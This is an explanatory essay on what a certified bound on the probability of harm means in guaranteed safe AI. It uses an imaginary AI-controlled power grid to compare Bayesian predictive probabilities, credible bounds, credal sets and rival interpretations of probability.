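# What a bound on the probability of harm means when it is computed inside a Bayesian or credal world model

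## How a world model yields a number for the probability of harm

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that would let developers deploy an AI system only if they had a quantitative argument that it is safe. The idea comes from older branches of engineering, where aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must meet strict certification standards. The argument might give a bound, such as a probability of harm below one in a million per year. This bound comes from a mathematical model of the world, and its meaning depends on how the model treats what its builders do not know.

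*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and described its three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to an AI system's actions. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which in this case is the statement that the probability of harm is below a given limit, together with the argument for it. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether those outputs lead to harm in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that testing could fill this gap. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though evaluators had examined it for several months.

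Their definition is loose. The guarantee may rest on a single world model, a set of models or a distribution over models. It may take the form of a proof, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds in the limit of unlimited computation) or some comparable assurance. This looseness is reasonable in a position paper meant to gather several research agendas under one name. But it means that two systems could both qualify, and have identically worded certificates, even though their developers had established quite different things.

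The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m behind a programme to build systems of this kind. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, was a lead author of the 2024 paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let an autonomous system act only within agreed specifications, and named balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration. ARIA has since stopped the programme's machine-learning strand. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity, where, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the need is most urgent.

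Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves £18m from machine learning to tooling, meaning software that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs at scale. Ammann still wants specifications that can express an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. The thesis also calls for a framework that allows both Bayesian uncertainty, which is expressed as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which is not assigned a single probability. The specialists described on ARIA's *Funded projects* page include researchers in imprecise probability, the mathematics of Knightian uncertainty. Ammann still lists power grids among the systems to model once the tools have matured.

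### From theories and data to a probability

In an imaginary example, an AI system controls a regional power grid and has the certificate "harm below one in a million per year".

The safety specification first defines the harm event, which is the yes-or-no outcome whose probability the certificate limits. For the grid, the harm event could be that, during one year of operation, someone is injured in a blackout that the controller caused and would not have been injured had the controller done nothing. The comparison with doing nothing follows an example in Dalrymple's thesis. It matters because some blackouts would happen under any controller.

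A theory is one complete probabilistic hypothesis about how the data and harm come about. Suppose the engineers can think of three.

- Independent failures: harm requires both the controller and its backup to fail, each does so with probability 1 in 10,000 per year, and neither failure makes the other likelier. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the rule for such cases, which is to multiply. The result is 1 in 100 million.
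- Shared fault: a flaw in common software occasionally disables both at once, and harm comes at 2 in 10 million per year.
- Storms: severe weather pushes the grid into states that neither the controller nor the backup can handle, and harm comes at 1 in 10,000 per year.

Each of these figures is a harm rate, the long-run frequency of harm per year of operation. Harm from a grid that runs year after year plausibly has such a rate, but not every kind of harm does. For example, it is hard to say what the long-run frequency of an unprecedented event would be. Dalrymple and colleagues use frequencies when they suggest that society could mandate a level of safety as the number of adverse events of a given size per year.

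The certificate gives a yearly probability, so the rate needs converting. If harm events arrive independently at a constant rate λ per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of one in a million per year, the probability for a single year differs from one in a million only in the seventh significant digit. The gap between λt and the probability grows with λt, and a rate of one event per year gives a yearly probability of 63%. At one in a million per year, the probability of harm over thirty years is about 3 in 100,000, and the probability that at least one of a thousand independent grids causes harm is about 1 in 1,000 per year. If the rate changes with the seasons or as equipment ages, the integral of the rate over the period replaces λt.

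The engineers now give each theory a prior, its weight before they take the data into account. These weights are credences, degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. Suppose the data come from a ten-year trial in which the controller caused no harm and no disturbance cut off two districts at once. Each theory assigns that record some probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the products so that they sum to one, which gives the posterior:

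P(T | D) = P(D | T) P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) P(T′)

Here T is a theory, D the data, and the sum runs over all the theories T′.

| Theory | Harm rate per year | Prior | Probability of the trial record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 100 million | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shared fault | 2 in 10 million | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Storms | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The products are 0.35, 0.14 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives the last column. The trial made the storm theory five times less credible. It could not have raised the probability of a fourth theory that nobody had thought of, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the data. The assumption that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior is usually called realizability.

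A realistic world model would have far more than three theories, perhaps every program in some language, which would make exact calculation infeasible. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to draw samples from the posterior, or using sequential Monte Carlo, a method that keeps a population of candidate theories and refines it as data arrive. Both methods approach the right answer with enough computation, but with less they can miss important theories. A sampler that draws 100 theories from the grid's posterior has a 13% chance (0.98 to the power 100) of never drawing the storm theory, in which case the estimated probability of harm would be around 6 in 100 million.

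Some engineers would object at an earlier step, the choice of priors. They may have no good reason to give the storm theory a weight of 0.10 rather than 0.01 or 0.30. Dalrymple notes more generally that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model define a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the specification against each one. On the grid, this would cover, for example, how households respond to a price signal.

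A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. It is usually closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members. The upper probability of an event is its largest probability under any distribution in the set, and the lower probability is its smallest. Engineers who decline to choose weights for the three theories can use every possible weighting of them as their credal set. Harm then has a lower probability of 1 in 100 million and an upper probability of 1 in 10,000, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged.

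### Four statements in the same words

"Harm below one in a million per year" could abbreviate any of the following, and the grid does not fare equally well on them.

- A predictive probability is below the limit. This is the probability of harm averaged over the theories, with each theory's posterior as its weight. For the grid it comes to 0.70 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.28 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.02 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.1 in a million, so the certificate fails. The storm theory supplies 97% of the total.
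- A credible bound on the harm rate is below the limit. A credible bound is a value that the unknown rate lies below with a stated posterior credence. The two milder theories hold 98% of the posterior between them, and neither puts the rate above 2 in 10 million. The certificate holds with 98% credence, though not for someone who insists on 99%.
- An upper probability over a set is below the limit. With every weighting of the three theories in the set, the value is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high.
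- A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ is below the limit. The standard case is a confidence bound, which comes from a procedure that covers the true harm rate in a share 1 − δ of repeated datasets. Ten years without harm, taken alone, give a 95% confidence bound of 0.3 per year, since at any higher rate such a decade would occur less than 5% of the time. In other results the 1 − δ refers to repeated training runs.

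All of these figures are calculated correctly, yet they range from 2 in 10 million to 3 in 10 for the same ten years of operation. Only the credible bound would let the controller keep its certificate. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the confidence bound doesn't use the engineers' theories. But the small numbers come from those theories. All three give a decade without harm a probability of at least 0.999, so the absence of harm in the trial hardly helps to distinguish between them.

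Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, and argue that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher. A Level 8 verifier can run for a finite time and still bound how much of the system's state space it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound bound, so the "true probability" of failure must be no greater than the verifier's value. This includes a formal proof that the probability of failure is zero, "relative to the world model". Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for humans to read and check.

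These levels describe how well the verifier calculates a probability but don't define that probability. "True probability" most likely means the exact value inside the model, as opposed to the verifier's approximation of it. If so, the sampler that missed the storm theory falls short of Level 9, because it reported 6 in 100 million when the exact predictive probability was 2.1 in a million. For a verifier that used the credal set, the exact value would be 1 in 10,000. If "true" instead refers to how often real grids cause harm, a proof about the model applies to that frequency only if we also assume the model is right.

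In the formal definition in the paper's appendix, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions, which may contain just one member or may be a credal set. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The definition lets whoever writes the specification choose how to get from a set of distributions to one value. They could take the maximum, which yields an upper probability, or an average if they have weights for the distributions.

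Other passages in the literature differ on how to get the number. Those on sampling from a posterior over theories suggest a predictive probability. Dalrymple's thesis leans towards the worst case, because Dalrymple prefers a guarantee that holds under every plausible initial condition of the deployment. Another passage uses frequencies. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This is a rather weak confidence statement. A car that failed once per million miles on average would still drive a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so "probably" means 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.

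One footnote in the 2024 paper connects the model to the world. According to the footnote, if a proof shows that a policy meets its specification over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the policy will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid controller acts once an hour and ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 0.991 for a year of 8,760 steps. Even with a flawless proof of zero harm, the probability of failure could still be nearly 9 in 1,000. Reducing that to one in a million requires an ε of about 1 in 9 billion per hour, and the proof cannot supply ε, because ε is a credence about the world model.

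## What the number could refer to

The one-in-a-million limit could describe how often grids like this one cause harm, a physical tendency of this particular grid, or how strongly its engineers believe that harm will come. The certificate's wording fits all three, and people have confused them in older fields too. Watson (1994) pointed out in *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis* that people often take the probabilities in safety analyses of nuclear and chemical plants as measures of physical properties of the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests treating the rival interpretations as refined versions of different concepts, so more than one could be legitimate. Whoever signs a certificate still needs to know which concept it uses, because that determines which facts would make it true.

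### Frequency

On the simplest reading, a probability is the share of cases in which something actually happens. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. On this reading, the grid certificate means that, of all the years in which grids like the certified one operate, fewer than one in a million will contain a harm event. Whether that is true depends on the complete record of those years.

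But there may never be enough years. In a class of n years, the frequency of harm can only be a multiple of 1/n. If the class is this one grid over a thirty-year life, the frequency will be either zero or at least 1 in 30. Even a thousand such grids would run for only 30,000 years in total. The certificate is therefore true only if harm never happens, which is a much stronger promise than the engineers meant to make. For a system deployed once, on a single task, the frequency is 0 or 1, so a limit of one in a million means the same as a limit of one in two. Deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, causes no special difficulty here, because one can count failures whatever their cause.

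Frequentists can get round the shortage of years by imagining more of them. The certificate would then mean that if this grid ran for an unlimited number of years under the same conditions, the share of years with a harm event would settle below one in a million. The philosopher Alan Hájek attacked this idea in *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), and several of his arguments apply to the grid. The imagined situation is bizarre, since a grid that ran for a billion years would outlast its equipment and its climate. There may also be no fact about what would happen in it. Even a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. The limiting frequency can also depend on the order of the cases. If infinitely many cases include harm and infinitely many don't, one can rearrange them to produce any limiting frequency from 0 to 1. This is a problem for frequencies across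 grids operating side by side, which lack the natural order that years have.

A frequentist can reply with the law of large numbers. If the trials are independent and each has probability p, the limiting frequency equals p with probability 1. But this theorem uses probability in both its assumptions and its conclusion, so it can't define probability.

The phrase "under the same conditions" is also awkward when the software is deterministic. If the demand, the weather and the state of every component were identical each year, the controller would do the same thing each year. Unless chance entered somewhere else, harm would occur every year or never. A frequency between 0 and 1 requires the inputs to vary, and its value depends on which inputs vary and in what proportions.

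This is a form of the reference class problem: an event belongs to many classes, and its frequency differs between them. Suppose that all AI-run grids have had 3 harm events in 10,000 years of operation, those on stormy coasts 2 in 500 years, and those with a certain backup system none in 800 years. For a grid in all three classes, the frequency per 10,000 years could be given as 3, 40 or zero. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but there may be no statistics for coastal grids with that backup, and the narrowest class contains only this grid. Classes can also change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a million safe miles by an autonomous car might stop being a good guide if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

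Many philosophers have considered this problem fatal to frequentism. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other interpretations face versions of it, unless they are so uninformative that they can't explain why anyone should act on a probability. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that "the probability of harm" is always short for "the probability of harm given that the grid is coastal", or given some other description. There is then no need to ask which figure is the real one, but Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure to act on. The obvious choice is the figure based on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what counts as relevant without an appeal to probabilities, as Hájek (2023) remarks in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*.

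*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem for people who make many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. That might help a company with thousands of similar deployments and frequent minor failures, but it helps much less with one grid and a harm that nobody has yet seen.

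### Propensity, or objective chance

Karl Popper wanted an interpretation of probability that applies to single cases. In a 1959 paper, he imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die, which lands on six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still about 1 in 4, but we would give a six a probability of 1 in 6 on each throw of the fair die. Popper concluded that the probability belongs to the set-up that produces the outcome. On this propensity interpretation, a probability measures the strength of an event's tendency to happen (*Four concepts of probability*, 1981).

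The certificate now reads: "This grid and its surroundings have a tendency of strength less than one in a million to produce a harm event in the coming year." A physical fact about the grid and its surroundings would make this true, whether or not a blackout follows. The great advantage of a tendency over a frequency is that it also makes sense for a system deployed once. But one harm-free year is compatible with almost any tendency. To estimate the tendency, the engineers need either many repetitions of the set-up or a physical theory they already trust. If they use repetitions, they must also decide what counts as the same set-up.

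With deterministic software, the tendency has to come from outside the program. Suppose the controller mishandles one particular combination of demand, wind and line faults. It fails whenever that combination occurs, so a figure of one in a million can describe only the tendency of the surroundings to produce the combination. Weather and worn equipment may have such a tendency. An attacker searching for the combination probably has no stable tendency to produce it, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that AI systems will often face such attackers.

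If the surroundings are deterministic too, there may be no chances left except 0 and 1. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interpretations of "probability"*, calls assigning propensities in deterministic cases a mind projection fallacy, which mistakes an observer's uncertainty for a property of the thing observed. Michael Strevens's *Bigger than Chaos* (2003) defends objective probabilities for some deterministic systems. A roulette wheel, for example, is so sensitive to the speed of the spin that almost any smooth spread of speeds gives the same proportions of red and black. Storms may have objective probabilities for a similar reason, but this reasoning doesn't apply to whether a programmer made a mistake three years ago, because the mistake is either in the code or it isn't.

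Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty in *Why Propensities Cannot Be Probabilities* (1985). He argued that propensities run from causes to effects, whereas conditional probabilities run both ways. Suppose a relay on the grid fails in a given year with probability 1 in 1,000. A blackout follows half of these failures, and without a failure a blackout has probability 1 in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the relay failed, given a blackout, is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0000999), or about 83%. This is an ordinary conditional probability, but the blackout has no tendency to make the relay fail beforehand, so it is hard to see what propensity the 83% could measure.

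This is Humphreys' paradox. Hájek notes that Donald Gillies denies that it forces anyone to accept propensities that break the standard rules of probability. *The propensity theory* (2007) uses Judea Pearl's work on causality to restate the theory, and offers this as a solution to both Humphreys' paradox and the reference class problem. In the grid calculation, the paradox matters for the weights on the theories. Each theory predicts harm forwards in time, so its harm rate could be a propensity. But the posterior weight of 0.02 on the storm theory comes from reasoning backwards, from the trial record to the theory that best explains it. Ten quiet years have no tendency to make a theory of storms true or false, so even someone who believes in propensities needs another interpretation for the weights.

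### Credence

On this reading, the certificate means that, given what we know, our degree of belief that this grid will cause a harm event in the coming year is below one in a million. Whether that is true depends on facts about the believers and what they know. This reading applies to a system deployed once and to deterministic software, since people can be unsure whether a program contains a flaw even though the answer is already fixed.

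*Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to put a number on such a belief. The first uses bets. An engineer whose credence in harm is exactly one in a million would pay £1 for a ticket worth £1 million if harm occurs, and would sell the ticket at the same price. The second uses a comparison. The engineer is as unsure about harm as about randomly drawing the only red ball from an urn of a million balls. The urn seems better suited to catastrophes, because the money from a winning ticket may be worth little after one.

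Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, used bets to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Someone with credence 0.6 in harm and 0.6 in no harm would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if harm occurs and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, and so is sure to lose 20p. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage drew a similar conclusion from preferences among actions. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

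One engineer can still have a credence of 1 in a billion and another 1 in 100, and both can be perfectly consistent. This is why critics say that a credence is merely someone's opinion. Engineers object on practical grounds. According to *The Inapplicability of the Concept of Subjective Probability*, nobody minds where the prior came from if the data soon outweigh it, but engineers seriously question the whole approach when there is little data. The paper also says that researchers have made very little progress in calibrating the people who supply the priors. A certificate about very rare harm will usually have little data behind it.

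One reply is that a credence can depend on information without depending on taste. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching in, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued that two reasoners with exactly the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. The example shows that risk depends on what people know, but not that their knowledge always fixes one number. Two engineers could read the same files on the grid and still give the storm theory different priors, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which of them has made a mistake.

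*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) sensibly concludes from a similar dispute that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem of the individual case, because we still have to find out which objective considerations should constrain credences.

### Two bridges between the readings

A known chance is the clearest example of such a constraint. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis called the constraint the Principal Principle:

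C(A | the chance of A at time t is x, and E) = x

Here C is a reasonable credence before any evidence comes in, and E is any admissible evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on A only through A's chance. The grid's past record is admissible, but a reliable report from next year that a blackout occurred would not be. Anyone who had that report should believe it and ignore the chance.

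The principle also implies that people who don't know the chance of harm should set their credence in harm to the average of the possible chances, each weighted by their credence that it is the right one. If the harm rates in the three grid theories are chances, this average is the predictive probability, 2.1 in a million. Lewis's principle therefore justifies the averaging, but it doesn't determine where the weights should come from. Lewis also denied that a deterministic world has chances between 0 and 1. If he is right and the world is deterministic, then "the chance of harm is below one in a million" means that harm will not happen.

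De Finetti approached the matter from the other side and tried to do without chances altogether. De Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, by which he meant that it exists only as somebody's belief. His representation theorem explains why people can nevertheless talk about unknown chances and make no mistakes in their calculations. It concerns beliefs that are exchangeable, which means that a person's credence in a sequence of outcomes depends on how many are harmful and not on their order. An engineer with exchangeable beliefs finds "harm in years 3 and 7 only" exactly as credible as "harm in years 1 and 2 only". If this holds for a sequence that could go on forever, then there is exactly one distribution F for which

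P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

where each x records whether one year brings harm and k is the number of harmful years among the n. The formula is the one that a believer in chance would use for an unknown yearly chance θ with prior F. The engineer need not believe that θ is real. The theorem also implies that the engineer is certain, or has credence 1, that the frequency of harm would settle down in the long run, with F as the credences about where.

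For the grid after its trial, F is the posterior over the three harm rates. The credence in harm in both of the next two years is about 2 in 10 billion, 47 times what it would be if the years were independent. It is higher because one harmful year would be strong evidence for the storm theory and would raise the credence in harm the year after to just under 1 in 10,000. Exchangeable beliefs thus allow for learning, which independence would rule out.

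Exchangeability is still a substantial assumption. It fails if the engineers expect the equipment to age, the climate to change or the developer to update the controller, because they would then give a late failure a different probability from an early one. It doesn't apply to a system deployed once, unless someone regards the deployment as one of a series. Deciding which cases belong to one exchangeable series is much like choosing a reference class, except that the choice is now explicitly a judgement.

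### Probability of frequency

Risk engineers mostly settled on a compromise that uses two of the readings together. Kaplan and Garrick thought the frequentists and the subjectivists were both right and had been using one word for two ideas. They kept "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, including imagined ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge, with frequency providing the scale for probability. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, "probability 0.632" means the confidence a person has that a blind draw will give 632 or less. A person can have the same confidence about a horse race that will be run only once.

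Kaplan and Garrick had a practical reason for using both probability and frequency. Whenever analysts presented a calculated risk, someone would ask how confident they were in it, which is a strange question if the risk already expresses their confidence. Kaplan and Garrick gave the question a meaning by imagining the same course of action taken very many times. The frequency of harm in that experiment is unknown, so the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values. For turbine shutdowns at a power plant, they imagine running the plant for "millions, and millions of years". The analyst bases the prior on general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the plant's own record. The analyst must still decide which plants are similar, so the reference class problem remains in the choice of prior.

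Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, built a distribution for the frequency of nuclear reactor meltdowns from the operating record, including near misses. They then used Bayes' rule to update it, treating the estimate from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment, as further evidence.

The grid's credible bound then means that we are 98% confident that, in the imagined experiment of running the grid for very many years, harm would occur in no more than 2 in 10 million of those years. Kaplan and Garrick get a single probability by taking the mean of the curve. This mean is the predictive probability, and it exceeds the grid's limit, although the 98% bound does not.

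The imagined experiment is a hypothetical frequency and seems open to Hájek's objections. George Apostolakis offered a way to avoid them in a 1990 *Science* article, which Flage and colleagues quote: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." He argued that there is only one kind of uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and that separating it into types is a convenience for studying complex systems. De Finetti's theorem supports this view, since it lets an analyst calculate with an unknown frequency without claiming that the million-year experiment has a definite result. The statistician Robert Winkler, whom Flage and colleagues also cite, likewise found separating uncertainty into types fundamentally flawed but useful in practice.

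A regulator's decision can depend on which experiment the engineers imagine repeating, even if they choose it only for convenience. Suppose the engineers have 8% credence that the controller's deterministic software contains a certain flaw, which the surroundings would trigger in 1 year out of 100,000, and no other source of harm exists. If the imagined experiment reruns the grid with the same software, the flaw is present every time or never. The engineers then have 92% credence that the frequency of harm is zero and 8% that it is 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit of one in a million. If the experiment instead has the developers write the software afresh each time, and the engineers are sure that 8% of the versions would have the flaw, they are certain that the frequency of harm is 8 in 10 million. The probability of harm is 8 in 10 million in both cases, but a regulator who wants 95% confidence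 that the frequency is below the limit would reject the first description and accept the second, for the same controller.

The regulator can prevent this by specifying the experiment in advance. For a decision about whether to switch on one particular controller, it makes sense to keep the software fixed, because the public will be exposed only to that version.

### Whose belief the computer has calculated

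To state the probability of harm as a frequency, a certifier needs a large population of similar systems, and few AI systems will have one large enough for harms this rare. To state it as a chance, the certifier needs a physical account of the system's surroundings that gives definite chances, and must vouch for that account. With only a posterior over theories, the certifier can state only a credence. This is true even if every theory in the model describes frequencies or chances, because the weights on the theories are credences.

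A credence must be someone's degree of belief. Flage and colleagues observe that in textbook decision analysis, the person who assesses the probabilities also makes the decision, so it does no harm that they are personal. In practice, analysts usually assess the probabilities and somebody else decides. With a computed world model, the work is divided among more parties. Engineers choose the priors, a sampler approximates the posterior, and in Ammann's plan AI agents would help to write the formal models. The resulting number is the credence a person would have if they accepted all the theories, priors and likelihoods and had learned nothing except the data. If the prior covers every program in some language, probably nobody is in that position.

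Flage and colleagues write such a probability as P(A | K), where K is the background knowledge behind it, including the assumptions. The same number can come from a K with good models and plentiful data, or from one with strong assumptions and experts who disagree. They therefore want assessors to report K with the number. A regulator who has examined K and accepts it can adopt the posterior as their own belief. One who has doubts can treat the computed figure as one piece of evidence about how often harm occurs, weighted by how far they trust the model, as Apostolakis and Mosleh did with the Reactor Safety Study.

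## Average probability of harm versus an upper bound on the harm rate

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open whether a certificate limits the predictive probability of harm or a credible bound on the harm rate. The predictive probability is the mean of the posterior. If θ is the unknown probability of harm in a year and D is the data, then

P(harm next year | D) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = E(θ | D)

The credible bound is a quantile of the same posterior. The 99% bound is the smallest b for which P(θ ≤ b | D) is at least 0.99. Safety assessors use both numbers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, mentions the expected failure rate as one possible measure but concentrates on a bound.

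The bound sounds like the more cautious choice, but either number can be the larger.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the engineers know only that a controller has run for T years without harm, and they start from a flat prior over yearly harm rates λ ≥ 0. At rate λ, the probability of T harm-free years is e^(−λT), so the posterior density is T e^(−λT). The probability of harm next year is 1 − e^(−λ), and its average over this posterior is 1/(T + 1). The posterior probability that the rate is below b is 1 − e^(−bT), which reaches 95% at b = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T.

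After ten years, the predictive probability is 1 in 11 and the 95% credible bound is 0.3 per year. The controller would need about a million harm-free years to get the predictive probability below one in a million, and about three million to get the bound below it. The bound is larger here because the engineers asked for 95% credence. The posterior mean is the 63% quantile, so a bound with 50% credence would be smaller than the mean.

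Suppose the engineers have 99.9% credence in a theory with a yearly harm probability of 10⁻⁹ and 0.1% credence in a theory with 10⁻². The 99% credible bound is 10⁻⁹, because the engineers have more than 99% credence in the milder theory. The predictive probability, which is the mean over the two theories, is 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻², or about 10⁻⁵. This is ten thousand times higher than the bound. If the limit is 10⁻⁶, the controller passes when the engineers use the bound, which is a thousand times below the limit, but fails when they use the predictive probability, which is ten times above it.

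The credible bound does not depend on how high the harm rate is under theories that exceed it. If the dangerous theory made harm certain, the predictive probability would rise to 1 in 1,000, but the 99% bound would still be 1 in a billion. In the original example, raising the required credence leaves the bound at 1 in a billion up to 99.9%, after which it jumps to 1 in 100.

The mean also has a weakness, because it doesn't bound the harm rate. If the dangerous theory is true, the yearly probability of harm is a thousand times the predictive probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of them correct. If the correct member expects harm and most of the others don't, the committee's average probability of harm will be too low. Bengio and colleagues therefore look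 for bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, though they also test a guardrail that uses the average.

Each number does limit the other, if only loosely. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and has mean m exceeds m/α with probability at most α. A predictive probability of one in a million therefore implies a 99% credible bound no higher than 1 in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out the opposite direction. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and will say nothing more. In the worst case the probability is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if not, so the mean is at most

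(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The doubt x matters as much as the claim y, and is usually far larger. An expert who claims a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that claim to guarantee a mean failure probability below 1 in 1,000. To guarantee a mean below one in a million, the doubt must be below one in a million, however low the claimed probability is.

Bishop and colleagues had in mind the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The regulators accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000 after a review showed that this would be enough for the plant as a whole. At one stage, people seem to have argued that reasonable confidence in the 1 in 10,000 claim made it safe to treat the 1 in 1,000 claim as true. By the formula, reasonable confidence is not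 enough without evidence about how often the system could fail if the stronger claim is wrong. Testing can provide some of that evidence, because a system that fails often will soon fail a test. With 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, its worst-case mean is about 1 in 95 before any tests and about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without failure.

With less extreme beliefs, the gap is smaller but can still change a system's safety class. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an expert's beliefs with a log-normal curve, which has a long tail towards high failure probabilities. They kept the most likely value at 0.003, inside a class that runs from 0.001 to 0.01, and varied the spread. When confidence that the system belonged to this class or a better one fell below about 67%, the mean moved into the next worse class. They also asked twelve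 experts to judge a nuclear safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system was in this class or better, yet their beliefs implied a mean of 0.01, the upper limit of the class.

### Which number a decision needs

Suppose harm would cost £10 billion, and the engineers could remove the risk for a year with a £50,000 backup. If the yearly probability of harm is θ, the expected loss without the backup is θ × £10 billion. Averaging this over the theories gives the mean of θ times £10 billion, so the expected loss depends on the posterior only through its mean. With the two theories above, it is about £100,000, so the backup is worth buying. Someone who used the 99% credible bound instead of the mean would get £10 and decide against the backup.

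*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* likewise concludes that a decision-maker who needs a single representation of earthquake hazard should always prefer the mean to a quantile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also starts with means. Under the NRC's *RG 1.174*, a guide to proposed changes at licensed reactors, an increase in the frequency of core damage counts as very small if it is below one in a million per reactor year. Operators compare the mean of the calculated distribution with this limit. They must also show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the assessment, because the mean covers only the uncertainties that the model includes.

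A quantile would suit a regulator who gets the same blame for every approved system whose true harm rate is above the limit, whether by a little or a lot. But the people living with the system have good reason to care how far above the limit the rate is.

The mean is also not enough if the engineers can learn more before they decide. Suppose one controller has a well-established harm probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, while another has the two-theory posterior. Their predictive probabilities are the same, so they are equally risky for one year on one grid. But if a test could reveal which theory is true, the engineers could scrap the second controller in the one case in a thousand where it is dangerous, and otherwise run it with a harm probability of 1 in a billion per year. Even without such a test, about 230 harm-free years, spread over any number of grids, would bring its predictive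 probability below one in a million, because that record has a probability of only 10% under the dangerous theory. A harm-free record of any length would not lower the first controller's predictive probability.

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a patient who has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, judging only by how common it is at the clinic. A specialist may be unwilling to act on this estimate before questioning the patient. Afterwards, an endoscopy may be reasonable even if the estimate is still 10%, because further questions would hardly change the estimate.

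The spread matters again when many systems depend on the same unknown theory. Suppose a developer installs one of these two controllers on a thousand grids. With either controller, the expected number of harm events is about 0.01 per year, but the probabilities of particular outcomes differ greatly.

| Grids harmed in one year | Rate known to be 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% credence in a shared dangerous theory |
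|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At least five | about 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 |

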